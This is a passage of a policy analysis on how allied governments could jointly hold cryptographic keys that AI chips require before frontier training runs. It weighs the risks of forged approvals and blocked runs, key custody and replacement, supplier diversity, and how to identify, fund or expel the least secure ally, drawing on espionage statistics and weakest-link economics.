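Allies can't easily avoid this by adding a separate stop order that needs only three signatures, because a host state could keep the order from reaching the chips. The renewal rule therefore determines how many allies it takes to stop a run.

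Separate rules for new runs and renewals also require chips that can distinguish the two. The security blocks in Petrie's basic design can't do this, so a faction could present a new run as a renewal and need only five signatures. A guarantee processor might be able to distinguish them by checking that the supposed renewal continues from weights the approved run produced.

A faction could also try to avoid the start rule by dividing a large run into small ones. Petrie and Aarne propose slowing this by delaying data that enters the system from outside. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a run ten times the limit would take at least 30 months.

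### Separate keys for batches of chips

Using different keys for different batches, as Petrie recommends, limits what one theft can unlock. If a cluster of 16,000 chips contains four equal batches, a thief with enough keys for one batch can use only 4,000 chips. A run that takes ten weeks on the full cluster would then take about 40 weeks and need more than 90 rounds of three-day licenses, which gives the allies much longer to notice the theft.

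Batches also limit the damage from blocking. If an adversary shuts down one batch from the start, the other three could finish the run in a little over 13 weeks, assuming engineers can reorganize the job. None of this works if each ally keeps all four of its keys in the same vault, because one break-in would compromise them all. Separate vaults and custodians would prevent that, but nine allies would have to guard 36 keys.

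### Equipment from different suppliers

Buying from different suppliers reduces the chance that one flaw compromises every ally. If one supplier equips all nine allies and has a 1 percent yearly chance of a flaw that exposes every customer, the chances of forgery and of a block are each about 1 percent. If three suppliers each equip three allies, and each supplier has a 1 percent chance of such a flaw, the chance of forgery falls to about 0.03 percent, but the chance of a block falls only to about 0.7 percent. The block risk stays higher because a single flaw exposes three allies, and the adversary then needs only one more to block a run but three more for a forgery.

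The chips themselves could combine parts from different sources. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement for two blocs that distrust each other, in which all data passes through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc. The device locks if their outputs don't match, so a backdoor in one processor can't release the chip. Countries outside both blocs can trust the device as long as they believe the blocs aren't colluding.

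But either bloc can lock the device by making its own processor give the wrong output. If each processor had an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt, there would be a 0.01 percent chance that both were and about a 2 percent chance that at least one was. Both blocs must also trust the enclosure that protects the part comparing the processors' outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

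Petrie applies the same principle within one chip, where some security blocks use different signature algorithms and others use no cryptography. A thief who broke one algorithm would still face the others. The blocks without cryptography rely on a long secret stored in the chip and shared with the authorizer, so the allies would have more secrets to guard and possibly lose.

### Waiting periods and a shared record

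Signatures made with a copied key are identical to the owner's, so the owner needs another way to detect the copy. One remedy is to record every signature in a shared log and have chips reject any approval missing from it. An ally that found an approval it had never given would know that its key had been misused. Major web browsers adopted a similar remedy after the DigiNotar break-in and now expect website certificates to appear in public logs.

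The record helps only if somebody reads it before the run gets far. A two-week wait between approval and start would give allies time to object, and would barely delay developers who asked for approval early. Requiring the same wait for every three-day license would be unworkable, so the wait suits new runs, new rules and new keys better than renewals.

The root key already has such a delay. According to ICANN, servers that check signatures with the root key must observe a new key for 30 days before trusting it automatically. If a thief used a stolen key to introduce a false successor, the real operator would have those 30 days to notice and revoke it.

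This remedy works against secret theft but not against a corrupt ally, because an ally whose own officials approved the signature wouldn't object. If one objection cancels an approval, the remedy also gives an adversary a new way to block runs, since one compromised ally can cancel any of them. If an ally can only disown its own signature, the other signatures remain in place, so the ally has no more power to block a run than the approval rule already gives it.

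A host state that kept the record could show its allies one version and the chips another. To guard against this, several allies would need to keep copies, compare them and sign each entry.

### Duress signals and secret signatures

Some burglar alarms accept a second code that turns them off as usual but silently calls for help. A custodian could similarly have a second key for signing under threat. If the chips reject that signature, whoever is making the threat can see that it hasn't worked, but if they accept it, it counts toward an illegitimate run. A waiting period before the run would help, because the chips could appear to accept the approval while the other allies canceled it.

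A duress signal is more useful to a threatened custodian than to a threatened government. A cabinet that gives in to trade sanctions has decided that resisting would be worse than complying, and may not want to risk further punishment by sending a warning. A spy who learned the signal could also send a false one and get an uncompromised key suspended.

Secrecy might work better for a government under pressure to refuse. With some threshold methods, a signature looks the same whichever six allies made it, so an ally could refuse in public and sign in private, much as a secret ballot protects a voter from threats. This secrecy conflicts with a shared record that names every signer. Letting only keyholders see the record wouldn't resolve the conflict, because in the example there is a 32 percent chance each year that an adversary has compromised at least one of them.

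Recording signers' names helps expose stolen keys, but anonymous signatures make it harder to punish an ally for its vote, so the allies have to choose which danger worries them more. They could use named signatures to start a run, where forgery does the most damage, and anonymous ones for renewals, where a single delay is harmful.

### Replacing a suspected key

If the allies each hold a share of one key, they can exclude a suspected ally by refreshing everyone else's share. If each ally has a separate key, the chips need a way to reject the old key and accept a new one. Petrie and Aarne would let an approved update to the guarantee processor change who may sign. Chips with permanent public keys would need spare keys installed at the factory and some memory to record which keys the allies had withdrawn.

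Petrie describes write-once memory that might hold such a record. But writing to it depends on a high-voltage source outside the security block, and an attacker who wanted to keep the old key valid could try to disable that source.

If six signatures were enough to replace a key, an adversary who controlled six allies could replace the other three keys and make its control permanent. If all eight other allies had to agree to replace the weak ally's key, an adversary would have about a 15 percent chance of controlling at least one of them and being able to block the replacement. Requiring only seven of the eight reduces that chance to about 1 percent, and an adversary would still need to control seven allies to force a false replacement.

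Even a well-run system replaces keys slowly. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* shows that the operator generated the current root key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began using it on 11 October 2026. The operator aims to replace the key every three years but used the previous one for eight. ICANN attributes the delay to the pandemic and a change of hardware. The operator had generated another replacement in 2023 but abandoned it when the old hardware reached the end of its life, according to slides from nog.fi, a Finnish network operators' group.

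The October switch went ahead as planned, although ICANN had reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Systems still trust the old key, which the operator plans to revoke only on 11 January 2027. That overlap makes sense when nobody suspects a theft, but after a real theft it would leave the thief three months to use the key.

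IANA's schedule keeps each new key on standby for about two years, so the operator can switch to it early if necessary. A standby compute key in every chip would similarly let allies replace a stolen key in days. The allies would have to store it well away from the active one, or a single theft could take both.

### Aarne and Petrie's safeguards

Aarne and Petrie add three safeguards to their system of expiring rules, and acknowledge that each has limits or could be abused. The first lets a majority extend existing rules. Approvers can abuse it by threatening to let the rules lapse, or by secretly extending old rules that everyone had agreed to replace.

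Chips could reveal secret extensions by reporting which version of the rules they were using, but an owner could falsely claim to have lost the chips that would expose an extension. An owner might also deliberately delay installing stricter rules. Once everyone else's chips had the new rules and couldn't go back, only that owner's chips would still be free of them.

Numbered signatures are meant to prevent double dealing by approvers. Each approver's key would sit inside a guarantee processor that put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and refused to sign two conflicting updates or extensions. This protects against forgery only if no copy of the key exists elsewhere, since a thief with a copy could use any number. Petrie and Aarne note a related problem: it is hard to prove that an approver did not sign something, because doing so would probably take evidence from every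 device that holds the key. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

The last safeguard is a baseline of computation that chips always allow, even without the required signatures. It might cover any job on a small cluster with a slow connection to other machines, and specific jobs that authorities had permanently approved, such as running a model they considered safe. A block would then do less harm, because the chips could go on serving users. The block would still stop a frontier training run, and Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would not accept being shut out of frontier development indefinitely.

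A baseline also helps anyone who wants to avoid the keys, because smuggled chips could use it without a license. If authorities permanently approved a model that later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could withdraw the approval. Petrie and Aarne find the right level hard to choose, since a generous baseline weakens control over the chips and a very restrictive one is almost the same as having none. If the baseline software has a security flaw, the allies can't fix it without the owners' cooperation.

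### What each remedy does to the two risks

The simplest protection against a block is to require fewer signatures, but this always makes forgery easier. Suppose nine allies change their rule from seven signatures to five. Blocking an approval then takes five allies instead of three, but forging one takes only five instead of seven. Every group that could forge an approval before still can, and no group gains the power to block, so the tradeoff holds whatever each ally's chance of compromise and however closely their risks are linked. In the example, the yearly chance of forgery rises from about 1 in 3 billion to about 1 in 500,000.

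| Remedy | Effect on blocking | Effect on forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer required signatures | Harder | Easier |
| Secret sharing | Same as separate keys with the same rule | Same, if nobody assembles the whole key |
| Refreshing shares | Restores lost shares | Much harder with old stolen copies |
| National key split two of three | Harder | Harder |
| Strict start, easier renewals | Harder during the run, easier before it | Harder to start a run, harder for allies to stop one |
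| Separate keys for batches | Less damage | Less damage |
| Three suppliers instead of one | Slightly harder | Much harder |
| Two processors that must agree | Easier | Harder |
| Waiting period and shared record | Some delay, and easier if one objection cancels a run | Harder with copied keys |
| Duress signal | Easier if a spy sends a false one | Harder through a threatened custodian |
| Anonymous signatures | Harder through coercion | Easier to hide a stolen key |
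| Replacing a suspected key | Harder, unless the suspicion is false | Harder after discovery |
| Majority extension of rules | Harder | Easier to keep using old rules |
| Numbered signatures | Little effect | Harder unless a copy of the key exists |
| Baseline computation | Less damage | Some computation needs no approval |

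## Identifying, strengthening or excluding the least secure ally

The allies have to know which of them is least secure before they can pay for a better vault, suspend a key or expel a member. They can easily pick the wrong country if they rely on the obvious evidence, which is each country's record of catching spies.

### Spy convictions in Europe and the United States

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) has produced the main European figures on espionage. Its first study covered 62 people involved in infiltration or insider espionage between 2010 and 2021, 42 of whom were convicted (FOI 2022). Estonia, with about 1.3 million people, accounted for half of the convictions, and the three Baltic states together for nearly two thirds, according to Politico.

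Estonia's many spy convictions don't necessarily make it the worst place in Europe to keep a compute key. The Swedish researchers concluded that the Baltic states were keen to demonstrate the threat and able to catch and convict spies. Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, adds that court outcomes vary across Europe as much as espionage laws do. *Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reaches a similar view. It counts 20 convictions of Russian spies in Estonia since 2009 and very few in larger allied countries, and credits Estonia's laws, the skill of its investigators and the will to use both.

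FOI's 2026 update covers 70 people whom courts in 20 countries convicted between 2008 and 2024. Russia was behind 47 of the cases, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, and China was second with six, according to Nordic Defence Sector. A summary by breached.company gives Estonia 19 convictions and Germany eight. If that is right, Estonia convicted spies at roughly 140 times Germany's rate per head, and differences in the number of spies can hardly explain a gap that large. But Estonia's half of the earlier 42 convictions would be 21, more than the 19 in the update, so either FOI changed its criteria or the summary is wrong. With numbers this small, a change of definition could change the countries' ranking.

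The American figures go back further. A Defense Department research center had counted 117 American spies by 1992, 150 by 2002, 173 by 2008 and 209 by 2017. Herbig (2017) explains in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* that some of the 36 people added in the last count began spying much earlier but came to light only after 2008.

Herbig found that long spying careers had become rarer. Of those who began between 1947 and 1979, 37 percent spied for five years or more, compared with 26 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 18 percent of those who began from 1990 to 2015. Herbig calls this heartening, but the decline may be partly due to the data ending in 2015. Nobody who began in 2012 could have reached five years by then, and anyone who began in 2000 and is still undetected isn't in the data.

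The most recent group also includes more leakers, export violators and other offenders who were not traditional spies. About 44 percent of the group held no current security clearance. Those people relied on accomplices, theft or memory, or passed on unclassified information. A government that vets its key custodians perfectly could still miss people like these.

### Why more convictions can mean fewer spies

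Suppose an adversary places ten spies in country A and five in country B. A catches and convicts eight of its ten, and B catches and convicts one of its five. A then has eight times as many convictions as B, but only two spies left, while B has four.

More generally, if a country has convicted c spies and catches a share d of all its spies, the number still at large is

c × (1 − d) ÷ d.

If a country has convicted four spies, one would remain uncaught if it catches 80 percent of spies, and 16 would remain if it catches 20 percent. To know d, the share it catches, the country would have to know how many spies it had missed.

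Conviction counts also don't show how quickly a country catches spies. Suppose two countries each get one new spy a year and eventually catch every one, A after two years on average and B after ten. In the long run, each convicts one spy a year, so their records look identical, but A has two active spies on average and B has ten. If B then learned to catch spies as quickly as A, it would convict eight extra people while clearing its backlog, so its record would look worse while its security was improving.

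Estonia's security service detained a record 16 people with ties to Russian intelligence in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Record Arrests Reported in Estonia Over Alleged Russian Intelligence Links in 2025*. The increase might reflect better detection, but the service also said that Russia had switched to low-level operatives, so there may be more spies of less value. Estonia can also take years to catch a spy. Fitzwilliam (2024), in *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin’s spies*, describes a Russian professor at a leading Estonian university who had spied for 14 years.

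A clean public record is also weak evidence that an ally is secure. If only half of all compromises become public, a strong ally with the earlier 2 percent yearly risk has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record over ten years, while the weak ally with a 20 percent yearly risk still has about a 35 percent chance.

### Other ways to compare allies

How long spies go undetected is more useful to know than how many are convicted, because it helps determine what fraction of the time a key is compromised. But it is known only for spies who were caught, so a country that never finds its most successful spies will have a misleadingly short average.

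Inspectors can check that a vault has two locks and that two people are present when it opens, but not whether one of those people is a Russian agent. Governments also keep the inspection results secret and usually know when the inspectors are coming. In a NATO country, the official who receives the inspectors may be the head of the national security authority, the job Herman Simm held in Estonia while spying for Russia.

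Cybersecurity indices are public but crude. The International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index scores countries on their laws, technical measures, institutions, training and cooperation, largely from questionnaires that governments fill in. The 2024 edition put Japan in its top tier with 45 other countries, despite the Chinese intrusion into Japan's defense networks a few years earlier.

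Unannounced tests would be more informative. A team from several allies could try to hack a government's signing office or offer its custodians fake bribes. Suppose each attempt has a 20 percent chance of working against the weak ally and a 2 percent chance against a strong one. Twenty attempts would all fail about 1 percent of the time against the weak ally and 67 percent of the time against the strong one. That is enough to identify a very weak ally, but not to distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance, because all 20 attempts would fail more than half the time in both cases. The allies could therefore sort themselves into broad groups but not rank themselves from one to nine. They might also object to foreign teams testing their officials with fake bribes.

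Even sorting Forethought's nine proposed members into broad groups would be guesswork. The Swedish data could cover three of them (Britain, Germany and the Netherlands) and the American data cover one, but neither covers the other five. None of these measures shows how a government would respond to coercion.

### Why a weak ally may stay weak

Even if everyone knew which ally was weakest, that ally might have little reason to improve. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained why using the example of an island where each resident maintains part of a sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so one resident's neglect can flood everyone.

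Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that each member has a veto over the total in weakest-link cases. He also found that underspending is milder than with ordinary shared goods, because others can make up for someone who contributes little to a shared army, but not for a gap in that person's section of a shared wall. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

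Varian applies the idea to computer systems and adds what security costs each member. With two countries, country i chooses its effort xᵢ to maximize

P(min(x₁, x₂)) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ,

where P is the chance that the system stays secure, vᵢ is what this is worth to the country and cᵢ is the cost of each unit of effort. Neither country gains by making more effort than the other. At best, the country with the lowest benefit relative to its costs sets the level for both. They could also get stuck at a lower level, since neither gains by raising its security alone.

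Suppose a large and a small country must both sign for a training run, and an adversary always attacks the less secure one. The adversary's yearly chance of success is 1 ÷ x, where x is the smaller of the two countries' security budgets in millions of dollars. A blocked run would cost the large country $2.5 billion and the small one $25 million. These invented numbers make the countries' preferred levels of risk match the 2 percent and 20 percent used earlier.

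1. The small country's total cost is its budget plus its expected loss, x + 25 ÷ x. This is lowest at $5 million, which leaves a 20 percent risk.
2. The large country would prefer budgets of $50 million each and a 2 percent risk. But anything it spends on itself above $5 million is wasted, so it also spends $5 million and has an expected loss of $500 million.
3. If the large country instead pays for both, its total cost is 2x + 2,500 ÷ x. This is lowest at about $35 million per country, which cuts the risk to about 2.8 percent.

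The large country's total cost falls from $505 million to about $141 million a year, even though the small country, which had been spending as much as its own stake justified, no longer spends anything.

This model best fits blocking under unanimity. Under a six-of-nine rule, the fourth-easiest target determines how hard a block is. An ally that is easier to compromise than that target could truthfully say that its own security is not decisive, which gives it even less reason to pay.

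### Paying the ally or penalizing it

Varian also considers making members pay for failures. When security depends on the weakest link, there should be a standard of due care, and a member that falls short of it should pay for the others' losses. Charging whoever causes a failure, regardless of how careful it was, does not generally produce the right effort. In the example, the standard would be about $35 million. The small country would meet it to avoid the much larger penalty, but its total yearly cost would rise from $10 million to about $36 million, and it might prefer to give up its key.

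In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2016) model agreements among many countries and find that when countries differ, cooperation fails without payments between them. With a well-designed payment scheme, an agreement that includes every country can be stable, because each member receives what it would have had outside the agreement plus a share of the gains. Some differences between countries can even help by increasing the gains from cooperating.

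The form of the payment may matter. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) reports an experiment in which 140 students in New Zealand played 30 rounds in pairs, as a richer and a poorer country. Cash worked better when the players' wealth was similar (6.25 units against 3.75), and direct contributions to the poorer player's share of the public good worked better when their wealth was very unequal (8.25 against 1.75). Theory predicted that the two would work equally well. When both were available, the richer players preferred direct contributions, even where cash would have served them better.

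Students playing a game are in a very different situation from allied governments, but the result for unequal pairs makes sense for compute keys. In the two-country example, an unconditional cash gift to the small country would not improve security, because that country already spends as much on security as it thinks worthwhile. Supplying guards, vaults or training would raise its security directly. Equipment from the host state could contain a backdoor, and a joint fund that let the ally choose among several suppliers would reduce that risk.

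Money cannot fix every weakness. A better vault doesn't help a government that depends on an adversary for trade or has ministers who sympathize with the adversary.

### Common standards and inspections

NATO already has something like a standard of due care. Its security policy, which members agreed in 2002, sets minimum rules for protecting the alliance's classified information. The rules include requirements that each country vet people before they see information above the lowest level of classification, and keep track of the most secret documents. The NATO Office of Security inspects the arrangements. But each country vets its own citizens, so the alliance depends on the judgment of the governments whose security is in doubt.

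In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published a more technical standard for protecting AI model weights. It defines five security levels, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most attacks by the most capable states. Keyholders could adopt similar levels and require, for example, that every signing office reach the fourth, which should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers.

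The allies would first have to adapt RAND's security levels. The weights of a large model can fill terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave a network is a useful defense against theft, but it would do little to protect a compute key small enough to fit in a text message. RAND's levels also focus on theft, while a keyholder has to both protect its key and be able to sign on time.

Inspections also create a risk, because an inspector who visits all nine signing offices learns the weaknesses of each. To limit this risk, each inspection team could visit only a few countries and tell the other allies only whether an office had passed.

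### Shared custody sites

A weak ally could keep its key at a stronger ally's site. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia similarly keeps backup copies of government data in a Luxembourg data center that has protections like those of an embassy. A compute key could have the same status, with the weak ally's own custodian in charge and the stronger ally guarding the building. This would protect the key against burglars and many hackers, but not against a corrupt or coerced minister who gives the custodian orders.

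The ally that owns the building also gains some power over the key. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at bases in several European countries, with American troops in charge of the weapons. Incirlik in Turkey is widely believed to be one of these bases. After an attempted coup in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut the base's outside power for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander. The Americans had generators, but a signing office in that position might have missed its deadlines.

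Putting too many keys at one site would recreate the single point of failure the allies were trying to avoid. Under a six-of-nine rule, a fire at a site with four keys could block a run. Three sites with three keys each would avoid this, as long as none of them was in the host state.

### Austria and reduced access

Allies can also keep a member but share less with it. Several European services did this with Austria in 2018. On 28 February, police raided Austria's domestic intelligence agency, the BVT, while investigating alleged abuses by its officials, and seized large amounts of data. A Vienna court later ruled most of the searches unlawful. The interior minister belonged to the Freedom Party, which had signed a cooperation agreement with Russia's ruling party in 2016. Foreign services feared that their secrets were among the seized data, or that the ministry might expose them.

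Within months of the raid, partners reportedly began to restrict what they shared with the BVT. The BVT stopped taking part in the working groups of the Club de Berne, an informal association of European security services, though Austria remained a member. Experts from the club inspected the agency in early 2019, and a leaked report described serious weaknesses in its computer and building security. Austria replaced the BVT with a new agency in December 2021, almost four years after the raid.

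The exclusion was quick because it needed no treaty or vote. It was also incomplete, since Slovakia still told Austria in July 2020 that a man had tried to buy ammunition in Slovakia. Austrian authorities handled the warning badly, and the man killed four people in Vienna that November. Pressure from the exclusion probably contributed to the agency's reform, but the failures before the attack were also a strong reason.

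The partners had reacted to a public political event. In 2024, police arrested a former BVT officer on suspicion of spying for Russia, including in the years before the raid. If the suspicion is correct, the partners had shared most freely with the agency while a Russian spy worked there.

Giving a less secure ally less information would work less well for compute keys than for intelligence sharing. An intelligence service that receives less can still do much of its job, but a keyholder that receives less information about training runs still has a vote on them. It would have to follow the host, refuse everything it could not check, or abstain, which has the same effect as refusing.

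### Turkey and expulsion from a program

Turkey had been a partner in the American-led F-35 fighter program since 2002 and planned to buy 100 of the jets. In December 2017 it agreed to buy S-400 air defense missiles from Russia. American officials feared that the system's radar, and the Russians who helped run it, would collect information on how to detect the F-35.

The United States spent about a year and a half trying to persuade Turkey to give up its purchase of Russia's S-400 air defense system. The first parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 program. But Turkish companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving the work elsewhere, and it let some Turkish suppliers continue into 2022.

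The removal achieved its immediate purpose of keeping the aircraft away from the missiles. Neither it nor the sanctions Washington imposed in December 2020 persuaded Turkey to give up the missiles. Turkey remained in NATO, whose founding treaty has no procedure for expelling a member.

Expelling a keyholder that also supplied essential equipment could be just as slow. A host that expelled the Netherlands over a suspected spy, for example, might have trouble getting the machines that make the next generation of chips.

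### What expelling a member does to the two risks

Under unanimity, expelling the weak ally clearly reduces the risk of blocking. In the earlier example, the yearly chance that an adversary can block a run falls from 32 percent with all nine allies to 15 percent with the eight strong ones. Under a six-of-nine rule, the allies would have to decide whether to still require six signatures from the eight remaining members.

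| Members and rule | Yearly chance that someone can block | Yearly chance that someone can forge |
|---|---|---|
| Nine members, six sign | 0.009% | 0.0000035% |
| Eight members, six sign | 0.04% | 0.0000002% |
| Eight members, five sign | 0.001% | 0.000017% |

If the weak ally is expelled, keeping the requirement at six signatures makes a block more than four times as likely, and lowering it to five makes forgery about five times as likely. In the nine-member group, if the weak ally is compromised, the adversary needs three of the other eight to block a run and five to forge an approval. If the weak ally is secure, the adversary needs four to block and six to forge. Whatever the probabilities, the nine-member group therefore falls between the two eight-member options on both risks, so expelling a weak ally reduces both only if a more secure one takes its place.

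### Secure allies who are too much alike

The allies could avoid much of this trouble by admitting only the most secure and trusted governments from the start. But these governments tend to share intelligence already, buy from the same suppliers and think alike, so they may all fail together or all defer to the host.

Two hypothetical groups of nine allies each use a six-of-nine rule. In the close group, each ally has a 1 percent yearly chance of being compromised on its own, and there is also a 1 percent chance of an event that compromises all nine. In the mixed group, each ally has a 5 percent chance, and the risks are independent. The close group's chances of a block and of forgery are both about 1 percent. The mixed group's chances are about 0.06 percent for a block and 0.0001 percent for forgery, although each member is five times as likely to be compromised on its own.

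This overstates the benefit, because no real group would be fully independent. If the mixed group had no shared risk, the close group would be safer against a block only if its shared event happened less often than about once in 1,600 years.

Forethought's list falls between these two groups. An event that compromised all five of its Five Eyes members would give an adversary more than enough keys to block a run under a six-of-nine rule, but one too few to authorize it. If the Five Eyes countries and a few allies on the same networks held six or more of the nine keys, an event that compromised them all would also be enough to authorize a run.

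Deference is harder to quantify, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a useful comparison. The United States wanted its allies' support, and its case relied on faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons. Of the other eight countries on Forethought's list, Britain and Australia joined the invasion, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea gave political support. Canada, New Zealand and Germany did not support it. If support had counted as a signature, the United States would have had the six it needed, including its own.

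This example supports both sides. Five allies went along with the host, some with little enthusiasm for the war. But two of the three that refused belonged to the Five Eyes, so a close intelligence relationship doesn't guarantee agreement. Germany refused even though its intelligence service had supplied some of the faulty reports.

The power to expel members could make allies more deferential to the host state. In 1985 New Zealand refused entry to an American warship because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. Although New Zealand had not leaked anything, the United States cut back military and intelligence cooperation, and the following year it suspended its defense obligations to New Zealand under their alliance. If a host state could similarly exclude allies for disagreeing, the remaining keyholders would learn to sign its requests. An independent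 panel that judged members only against published custody standards would make such exclusions harder, though the host would probably have the best intelligence on which allies were compromised.

There is a reasonable case for accepting a few members that are less secure but whose suppliers, intelligence sources and interests differ from the host's. Other allies can help improve a new member's vaults and vetting within a few years, but they can do much less to make a close ally of the host more independent. The case is weaker if the new member is independent of the host because it depends on the adversary, for example for most of its trade. Such a member might reliably refuse the host's illegitimate runs, but it might also refuse legitimate ones whenever the adversary asked.
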